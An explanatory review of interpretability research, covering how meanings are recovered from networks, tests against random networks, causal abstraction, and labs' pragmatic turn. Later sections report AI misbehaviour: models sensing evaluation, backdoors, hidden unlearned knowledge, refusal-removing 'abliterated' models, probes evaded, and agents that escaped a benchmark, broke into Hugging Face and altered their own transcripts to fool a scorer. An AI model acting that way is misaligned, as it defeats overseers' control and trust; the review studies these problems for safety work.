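Guessing would give 10%. Dropout here switches off a random 20% of the hidden units during training. Networks trained with and without dropout recognised digits about equally well, so their accuracy didn't reveal how distinctive their internal relations were. In the standard networks, many wrong orders fitted the reference almost as well as the right one. Lässig suggests that dropout forces similar digits to share features, which makes the pattern more distinctive. The matching results come from only ten test networks of each kind.

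Lässig measures ambiguity as H(I | R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I once we know the representation R. With ten equally likely digits and no other information, the ambiguity is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Perfect matching reduces it to 0, and 38% accuracy guarantees only that it is at most about 2.9 bits. With two output units, matching did no better than chance, because A is as similar to B as B is to A. Matching improved as more units supplied more relations.

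The names of the digits, however, came from outside the test networks. If someone had swapped the labels 3 and 8 on the five reference networks, the method would have swapped them in every dropout network too, and the relations would have fitted just as well. Lässig replies that the decoders discover a structure, whereas a JPEG decoder imposes a convention. The matching also worked between networks with different hidden layers, which supports the claim about structure. It shows that a unit has the same place in one network as another unit has in the reference, but linking that place to the digit six requires a labelled network.

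Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure ambiguity given a context, such as the dataset and the kind of network, but suggests that a decoder could learn to infer the context too. One classifier could tell from a dropout network's output weights, with 99.8% accuracy, whether the network had trained on digits or pictures of clothing. That classifier had also learned from labelled examples. We could avoid labelled networks by comparing the table with the digits themselves, for example by checking whether 4 and 9 look as similar as two of the units are. That would fit a structural theory better, but we would still have to know what the digits look like.

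### Reading a mouse's neurons

Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, extended the question to the visual cortex of mice, where many neurons respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. The main data cover 12,894 neurons from one mouse that watched film clips. Lässig trained a transformer to predict each neuron's preferred angle from only the correlations among the responses of 512 neurons. The training used labelled neurons from one half of the data, and the test used the other half.

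The transformer's estimates of the neurons' preferred angles were off by 25 degrees on average. Guessing the same angle for every neuron gives an average error of at least 41 degrees, while a simple method that is also given the moment of the film each response belongs to gets 20. The transformer correctly identified whether the preferred angle was closer to horizontal or vertical for 79% of neurons, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer. For neurons that preferred diagonal edges, it did little better than chance.

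Symmetry explains why relations alone might fail here. Suppose the angles are divided into eight classes arranged in a circle, and the similarity of two classes depends only on how far apart they are. Moving every label the same number of places around the circle, or reversing their order, leaves the table of similarities unchanged, so 16 labellings fit equally well. When Lässig kept only the symmetrical part of the real table, matching recovered the order of the classes perfectly but could not identify the individual classes. The days of the week, which several language models arrange in a circle, would have 14 equally good labellings if they were evenly spaced.

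The real table is slightly asymmetric. In the mouse's primary visual cortex, neurons that prefer the most common angle respond more alike than neurons that prefer any other angle. When Lässig simulated a population with only this asymmetry, the transformer found the correct angles in all 15 runs. But the asymmetry only distinguishes one angle from the others, and the transformer had to learn which angle that was from labelled neurons. In a neighbouring brain area, it is a different angle.

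Lässig also tried the method on 33 other mice. It worked on unseen animals only when each sample mixed neurons from several mice, and only with responses to striped patterns, not natural films.

### Do different models converge?

Matching units across networks works only if the networks develop similar relations. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that they increasingly do. They gave different models the same inputs and compared which inputs each model represented as similar. Better models agreed more, even when one processed images and the other text. Huh and colleagues suggested that the models were approaching a single representation of the reality behind their data.

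*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions the measurements, arguing that larger models can score higher by chance. For example, if a study reports the best match between any two layers, two 12-layer models have 144 chances and two 40-layer models have 1,600. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared after the researchers corrected for chance by shuffling the data. Models still increasingly agreed on which inputs are nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1 and 100, even though the distances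 differ.

Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match over many layers, so they consider overall convergence still an open question.

Some of the similarity may come from the models' shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights, so training had made them less alike. The trained models were also most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

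How similar two models are also depends on which differences we ignore. If we compare them on ten inputs, and each state is a thousand numbers, allowing any linear map between the states will almost always give a perfect match, because some linear map can send almost any ten states to any other ten. If we require the distances between states to be equal in both models, models of different widths will almost never match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and what counts as the same.

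Even strong convergence wouldn't settle what the models represent. Landau and Keren point out that similarity between models raises the disjunction problem again. If two models both place horses in poor light next to dogs, they agree, but they might both represent dogs and be making the same mistake.

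## How can one tell whether a recovered meaning is right?

A theory of representation defines what would make an interpretation true, but researchers also need tests that a false interpretation would fail. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the task, because it made so many comparisons, without correcting for their number, that some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, since many of its methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

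### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, then used that description alone to predict whether the latent fires on marked tokens in passages of text. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

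The labels had some basis in the network's states, because the scores fell close to chance when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector every time a token appeared. A random network still turns the same token into similar states, so an autoencoder can find a latent that fires on "river" and a describer can label it correctly, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers.

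Another measure, how many different tokens activate a latent, did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained networks, a typical latent responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in random networks it responded to only one or a few at every depth. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a latent stands for anything more abstract than a word.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and compute

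p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Linear probes for whether a film review is positive beat guessing in every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes on 100 copies with randomized layers. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. Comparing against random copies measures what training added, whereas comparing against guessing also counts what the input supplied.

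The choice of random network matters too. For the locations of places, the researchers kept the trained embeddings of a small Pythia model and randomized only the later blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in coordinates, and passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 38%. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last layers. Hewitt and Liang's random tags are a different kind of control, which tests how much a probe can memorize.

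### Explanations as estimates

The same paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state in advance which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. For a probe, the question is which label goes with a state, the candidates are linear maps, and the error is the share of wrong labels. For a circuit, the question is what the network does when the rest of it is switched off. Researchers would then report the uncertainty and the alternatives they had ruled out, though the paper exempts exploratory work meant only to find ideas to test.

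An explanation can go wrong in four ways. The result may change with the random seed or the sample. Even the best candidate explanation may fit badly. The measurement may not match the claim, as when someone finds a property with a probe and reports that the network computes it. Several incompatible explanations may also fit equally well. More data helps with an unstable result but can't distinguish explanations that imply the same result for every test used.

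### Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping

One stricter test is whether the network reacts to changes as the proposed algorithm would. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this idea, known as causal abstraction, to define what it takes for a system to implement an algorithm.

In one of their examples, the input is four numbers, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm asks whether x₁ equals x₂ and records the answer as B₁ (1 for yes, 0 for no). It does the same for x₃ and x₄ and records B₂. Its output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ agree. The network has four units in its first hidden layer:

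h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

With p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₃ + h₄, the remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The test then has five steps:

1. Map the algorithm's variables to the network. B₁ is 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ is 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C is 1 when y = 0.
2. Run both on a base input, (0, 0, 1, 0). The algorithm gets B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0 and C = 0. The network gets y = 0.01, which also means C = 0.
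3. Run both on a second input, (1, 0, 1, 1). Now B₁ = 0, and h₁ and h₂ are 1 and 0.
4. Return to the base input and swap in the new values: B₁ = 0 in the algorithm, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 in the network.
5. Compare the outputs. In the algorithm, B₁ and B₂ are now both 0, so C = 1. In the network, p and q are both 1, so y = 0 and C = 1 again.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The procedure is the same as activation patching, except that the algorithm predicts the result of every patch.

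Swaps can rule out readings that fit every ordinary run. One of the XOR networks described earlier computes u₁ − 2u₂, where u₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and u₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), u₁ is 0, 1, 1 and 2. If we count u₁ as "on" above 0.5, it computes OR, and u₂ removes the case where both inputs are 1. If we count it as on only near 1, it computes XOR by itself and u₂ is unnecessary. To test these readings, we can copy u₁ = 2 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 0). Under the XOR reading, the output should be 0, because u₁ counts as off. The network outputs 2, which counts as a yes, as expected under the OR reading.

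### The non-linear representation dilemma

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore apply an invertible map φ to the hidden states, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and map back:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(h_base), φ(h_source)))

They train φ by gradient descent to make as many swaps as possible succeed. Usually φ is a rotation or something similar, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that.

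In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, if φ can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that every input has its own hidden state in each layer, as Nikolaou and colleagues showed for language models, and that for each possible output, every layer has some state that leads to it.

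This is roughly because a swap often creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces. Nothing then fixes which hidden state φ⁻¹ should return, so we can choose one that gives the answer the algorithm requires, which turns the map into a lookup table that contains the algorithm.

In practice, a modest neural network was enough for the map φ. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a neural network as φ, Sutter and colleagues matched the algorithm to Pythia models with random weights and got 100% of the swaps right, although such models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect only after the models were trained, and their accuracy rose roughly along with the models' own. But even linear maps sometimes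 scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task.

The choice of φ also affected which layers seemed to contain a variable. In a network trained on a larger version of the equality task, linear maps recovered the two comparisons much less accurately in the third layer than in the first two, while non-linear maps recovered them in all three.

If researchers test a proposed meaning using only linear maps between the network's internal states and the proposed variables, they may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly. If they allow any map, every proposed meaning will pass the test. Restricting the test to linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, so the test can't also establish that they do. Philosophers met a similar problem when early accounts said that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping links their states, and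 critics showed that this made implementation trivial.

Testing whether a map generalizes partly solves this problem, and Geiger and colleagues also recommend it. Setting aside a random share of the data isn't enough, because the maps for random networks passed on held-out sentences. A map that captures how a model tracks the order of names should also work for names that weren't in its training sentences. But when Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, the learned map failed.

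### How many explanations pass?

Even after the maps are restricted, more than one explanation may remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR.

They first searched for circuits that still computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then assigned logic gates to each circuit's neurons in every way consistent with the activations, which gave an average of 535.8 readings per circuit and 45,543 in all. Next they started instead from two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that passed every swap test. They found 159 perfect placements, with at least one for each algorithm.

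As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the numbers. In a network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, each of which could form a complete circuit with any working circuit in the earlier layers.

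The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these totals suggest, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate, incompatible explanation. Some of the 45,543 readings therefore describe the same way of computing XOR. Still, two different algorithms did pass the same causal test in the same network.

Redundancy is one reason that several explanations can fit the same network. Suppose units A and B both copy an input X of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's output, and so does a circuit with only B. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing the most concise faithful explanation, but these two are equally short, and both leave out half the mechanism. We can rule them out by intervening on the units. If we force A to 1 when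 X is 0, the network outputs 1, while the B-only circuit predicts 0. Forcing B rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, leaving only the explanation with both units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which works through this example, points out that in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

One reply is that science often accepts several explanations of the same thing. The modular addition network both adds angles and multiplies matrices, and these descriptions are compatible because they are at different levels. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but they had fixed both the level and the behaviour to be explained, so the reply doesn't resolve the conflicts between the explanations they found.

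A more practical reply is that several explanations are fine if each predicts and controls the network well enough. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic entities but make the same predictions. This is reasonable as long as the explanations agree wherever people will use them. But if someone trusted the A-only circuit and deleted A to stop the behaviour, B would still produce it.

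### Auditing a claim

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two papers that passed peer review with contradictory conclusions about how networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a shared platform for replications, criticisms and negative results, and a record of what each claim depends on, so that readers get a warning when someone refutes an assumption.

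They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The study passes checks on its data, altered prompts and reproducibility, but it measures only the probability of the answer "urgent". If the model scores "urgent" 1, "not urgent" 1 and an irrelevant word 3, the probability of "urgent" is 11%. A patch that lowers the irrelevant word's score to 0 raises that probability to 42%, although the model still doesn't favour "urgent" over "not urgent". The difference between the scores for those two answers stays at 0, so measuring it would have shown no effect.

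Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability claims on five dimensions. The table applies them to the claim that Othello-GPT represents whether each disc belongs to the player about to move.

| Dimension | What it asks | Evidence so far | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the method's scores match the effects of interventions? | Edits cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.10 | Compare predicted and actual effects square by square |
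| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the claim cover? | Late in a game, the right moves often appear before the full board does | Report the effect of edits at each stage of a game |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Seven other models learned similar board features | Repeat the edits on models with new random starts |
| Causal validity | Is the state necessary, sufficient and specific? | The predicted moves follow the edited board | Delete the ownership directions, then keep only those |
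| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people predict the model? | The rules of Othello turn a board into a list of legal moves | Ask people to predict the model's mistakes |

Two checks come before the table. The first compares the results with those from an untrained model, and the original probes passed it. The second restricts the maps a probe can use. The ownership probes are linear, which limits how much of the result can come from the probe itself, but researchers chose their labels after other labels had failed. The edits therefore matter more than the probes' accuracy, because relabelling the discs doesn't guarantee that an edit will change the model's moves.

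Barez and colleagues suggest measuring attribution faithfulness with the recovery score used in activation patching. If full recovery means zero errors on the altered board, the edits score (2.68 − 0.10)/2.68, or 96%.

This average can hide gaps in completeness. The edits might work well in the middle of a game and badly near the end, when the model seems to rely less on the full board. For stability, finding the same representation in another model isn't enough, because it may not do the same job there. The one-layer version of the model, for example, has a linear board but doesn't use it. For a language model, a stability test would also include paraphrases, which changed many of the autoencoder labels in Ladner and Althoff's tests.

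Causal validity has three parts. If M measures performance and S is the set of ownership directions, then

necessity = 1 − M(S removed) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(only S kept) / M(full model)

Edits measure neither, but they give some evidence of specificity, meaning whether an intervention affects only what it should. The error count includes every missing or illegal move on the altered board, so an edit that disturbed unrelated moves would have scored badly.

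Barez and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by how much it raises people's accuracy. For Othello-GPT, the rise would be close to zero on ordinary games, because anyone who can see the real board already knows that the model will almost certainly choose a legal move. The decoded board would help only where it differs from the real one. In those cases, people could use it to predict an illegal move before the model makes it.

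## How far have these methods restored knowledge of what large models represent?

How far interpretability research has succeeded depends on the aim. Nobody is close to completely reverse engineering a large language model, which would mean accounting for every part of the network. Researchers have had some success with the narrower aim of reading enough of a model's internal representations to answer one question, such as whether it represents a prompt as a possible test. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it may widen as models grow, so researchers could learn more every year and still fall behind.

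### Why Google DeepMind narrowed its aim

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on specific safety problems and testing often whether the work helps. Neel Nanda, a co-author, had come to think the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him.

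The team argued that the field's useful results had come from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding", and that a nearly complete account still felt far off. It also found that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complicated environments and long written reasoning.

The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how well they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. The team learned much more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, at which a simple linear probe did better. It now recommends choosing a proxy task, an objective test on which success would count as real progress towards the final goal.

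*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which put the model through 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehavior. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios its output mentioned a suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in its activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and those for the same sentence with "real". When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, its output mentioned the suspicion less often, and with some directions it misbehaved up to 8 or 9% of the time. Steering with random directions had neither effect.

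If the original rate had been 8%, 100 independent scenarios would all pass without a misaligned action only about once in 4,000 tries, so luck is a poor explanation. But 8 to 9% is the highest result from several settings, most of which gave 0 to 5%, and the previous model had misbehaved about 11% of the time without steering. The reason for the change is also unclear, because the steering results fit two explanations. The DeepMind team wrote that Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately chosen the most ethical action to pass the test, whereas Anthropic's researchers think that recognizing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

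The model's output had already revealed its suspicion, so the researchers didn't need its activations to discover the problem. They steered the activations to make the model less suspicious, then reran the same scenarios. Writing more realistic scenarios instead would have changed the test as well as the model's view of it. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stressed that simple steering had worked better here than more complex methods.

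### Anthropic's reasons a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Reading a model's written reasoning is an easy way to monitor it, but models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. For example, Sonnet 4.5 worked out "spider" as a step toward the answer "8" but never wrote the word, so a monitor that read only its text would have missed that step. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

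Recent misbehaviour by models is another reason to study their inner representations. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A model that adds a security flaw to a program might be sabotaging it or might be confused, and the code can look the same either way. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, which an investigation after the fact can't do.

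### The case for understanding the whole network

Cammarata thinks the outlook for a full account is far better than the field had feared. If most neurons are readable, researchers can study the network directly, using AI agents to run many experiments, without first training a second network to untangle it. He extends this claim to Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But Henry points out that Goodfire calls its one graph of a model that size "a hand-picked slice" and hasn't begun full audits at that scale.

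Some purposes could also require full understanding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes that developers can now find jailbreaks only by chance or by searching for them. If they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge the model has. Partial understanding can't support a claim that all jailbreaks are blocked, because an attacker needs only one that the developers missed.

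*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how pragmatic research selects its methods. It argues that researchers judge methods that read activations against methods that only look at behaviour, even though reading activations has extra drawbacks, and then keep whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it explains anything. The paper also faults natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be false.

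Similar doubts appeared in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years. A defender replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Another commenter thought the failure of the ambitious approach was entirely foreseeable. The DeepMind team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and accepts that it might succeed with more time.

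Proxy tasks protect researchers from spending a year improving a metric that means little, but someone has to think of each task. Researchers can easily design a test for suspicion of being evaluated once that suspicion has appeared in a model's output. It is much harder to design a test for a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

### What neurons can do without labelled examples

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether readable neurons are useful in practice. A neuron with activation a and output vector w offers two simple tools. We can use a to detect the neuron's subject in a text, and we can steer the model by adding the vector to its hidden state:

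h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength. They chose neurons in open-weight models using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and Jacobian lens readouts of what they write. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search made the choice, so the method needed no labelled examples and no further training.

The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Someone who already has good labelled examples therefore gains little by knowing what the neurons mean. The method is more useful against a new kind of misuse for which nobody has collected examples yet.

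Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model, which is possible because finetuning starts from the base model's weights. They tested the method on models that researchers had deliberately given hidden problems. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Comparing neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

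This method can reveal a backdoor without the trigger, which testing prompts can't do. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, too many to try, but the backdoor affects the weights whether or not anyone types the trigger. However, the auditor needs the base model for comparison, and a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by accident.

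Another test concerned unlearning, training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Developers often check the result with WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous subjects, and treat lower accuracy as success. But a model may answer incorrectly either because it has lost the facts or because something now stops it from using them. Shone and Dunlap examined models that others had trained to forget material about cyberattacks, and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. In the methods that generalized, the mechanism resembled a backdoor.

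A model's score on questions can't show whether unlearning erased the facts or only suppressed them. Other behavioural tests might, for example by rewording the questions or retraining the model slightly to see whether the answers return. If the answers returned, that would show the facts had survived, but not how unlearning had suppressed them. The neurons provide evidence about the mechanism as well.

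### When a direction doesn't control the behaviour

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports less success with backdoors. Over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has removed the direction for refusing requests. Some have been downloaded millions of times. This is a practical use of a recovered representation, although its purpose is to disable a safeguard. Anyone who alters a model this way could also add a backdoor, and the people who download it would have no easy way to tell.

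They therefore tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting such models with probes. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. They found no single setting that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family while leaving the models working. Steering with a direction derived from the trigger itself worked better, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger.

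A direction that helps researchers recognize a backdoored model's states may be useless for controlling them, just as BERT still predicted words well without the phrase boundaries that probes had found. Without the random directions for comparison, researchers might have mistaken any change in behaviour for partial success. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers, so whether steering appears to leave a model intact depends on the test used.

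### Investigating an incident from text alone

In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environments and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI. Henry reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used. METR's 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

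Monitoring written reasoning alone might have been enough to stop the attack. OpenAI said that its current monitoring system, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is a strong argument for trying this simpler method first.

The agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed others that were better hidden. A record of activations would have given investigators evidence besides what the agents wrote. But they might not have been able to interpret it, because current techniques work poorly on long agentic tasks.

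Anthropic had more success when it audited Claude Opus 4.6, which had answered English prompts in other languages. It used natural language autoencoders to decide where to look for the cause, then confirmed the cause in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that AI agents with these autoencoders beat the baselines on a benchmark that involved investigating a deliberately misaligned model. In both cases, the autoencoders' descriptions led to explanations that people could check in other ways.

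### The share of the computation nobody can read

Standard scores can understate how much of a model remains unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the state at just one layer of a language model with a reconstruction from one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

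Papers often report the share of the loss recovered instead:

(L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

where L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE its loss with the rebuilt states, and L₀ its loss with those states set to zero. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10. The autoencoder then recovers 97.5% of the loss. But suppose also that no model can get below 1.7, and that the loss above this floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is the training compute. The rebuilt states raise that part of the loss from 0.3 to 0.5, and a model trained with a thirtieth of the compute would do equally well. Whatever the model learned from the other 29 thirtieths could be missing from the dictionary.

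If we apply the same invented curve to the neurons that Goodfire ignored, a 2.9% rise in a loss of 2.0 would match training with about a third of the compute. The real conversion depends on the model, and Nanda replied to Bushnaq that the right curve is usually hard to find. But even a small rise in average loss can correspond to a lot of lost learning.

### Dependence on access to the weights

Nearly every method for reading hidden states needs the model's weights or at least its activations, and outsiders have neither for the leading closed models. testingthewaters points out that nobody outside the labs knows whether Goodfire's findings about neurons apply to models with unpublished designs. Open weights only partly solve the problem, because a model as large as Kimi K3 takes a lot of computing power to run and study.

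As a partial substitute for access to a closed model, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same text and reading its activations. This could catch a dangerous subject that both models recognize. It can't show what the closed model represents, and it is most likely to fail on what only the larger model has learned.

### Showing that something is absent

No current method can show that a model does *not* represent something, such as an intention to deceive. A probe may fail because its labels don't match the distinction the model uses, as with black and white discs in Othello-GPT. A lens may have no word for the concept, and a dictionary may have no latent for it, as with many London boroughs in the dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. To show that the concept is absent, researchers would have to rule out every form in which the network might store and use it.

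A failed search can still make a representation less likely, if we know how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit detects such goals 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9) ≈ 3%

Researchers can estimate the 70% detection rate by planting goals in models and counting how many the auditors find. But they learn little from this about goals that arise in other ways, and a model could also learn to avoid detection. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that drove a probe's detection rate to zero, although this required access to the probe or control over the model's training. If a model evaded detection completely, the audit would find nothing whether or not the goal existed, so the chance that it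 exists would stay at 10%.

Nanda proposes treating interpretability as one layer of defence among several, useful as long as it catches some cases the others miss. If one monitor reads text, another reads activations, and each misses 20% of cases independently, both miss only 4%, but if they always miss the same cases, the second monitor adds nothing.
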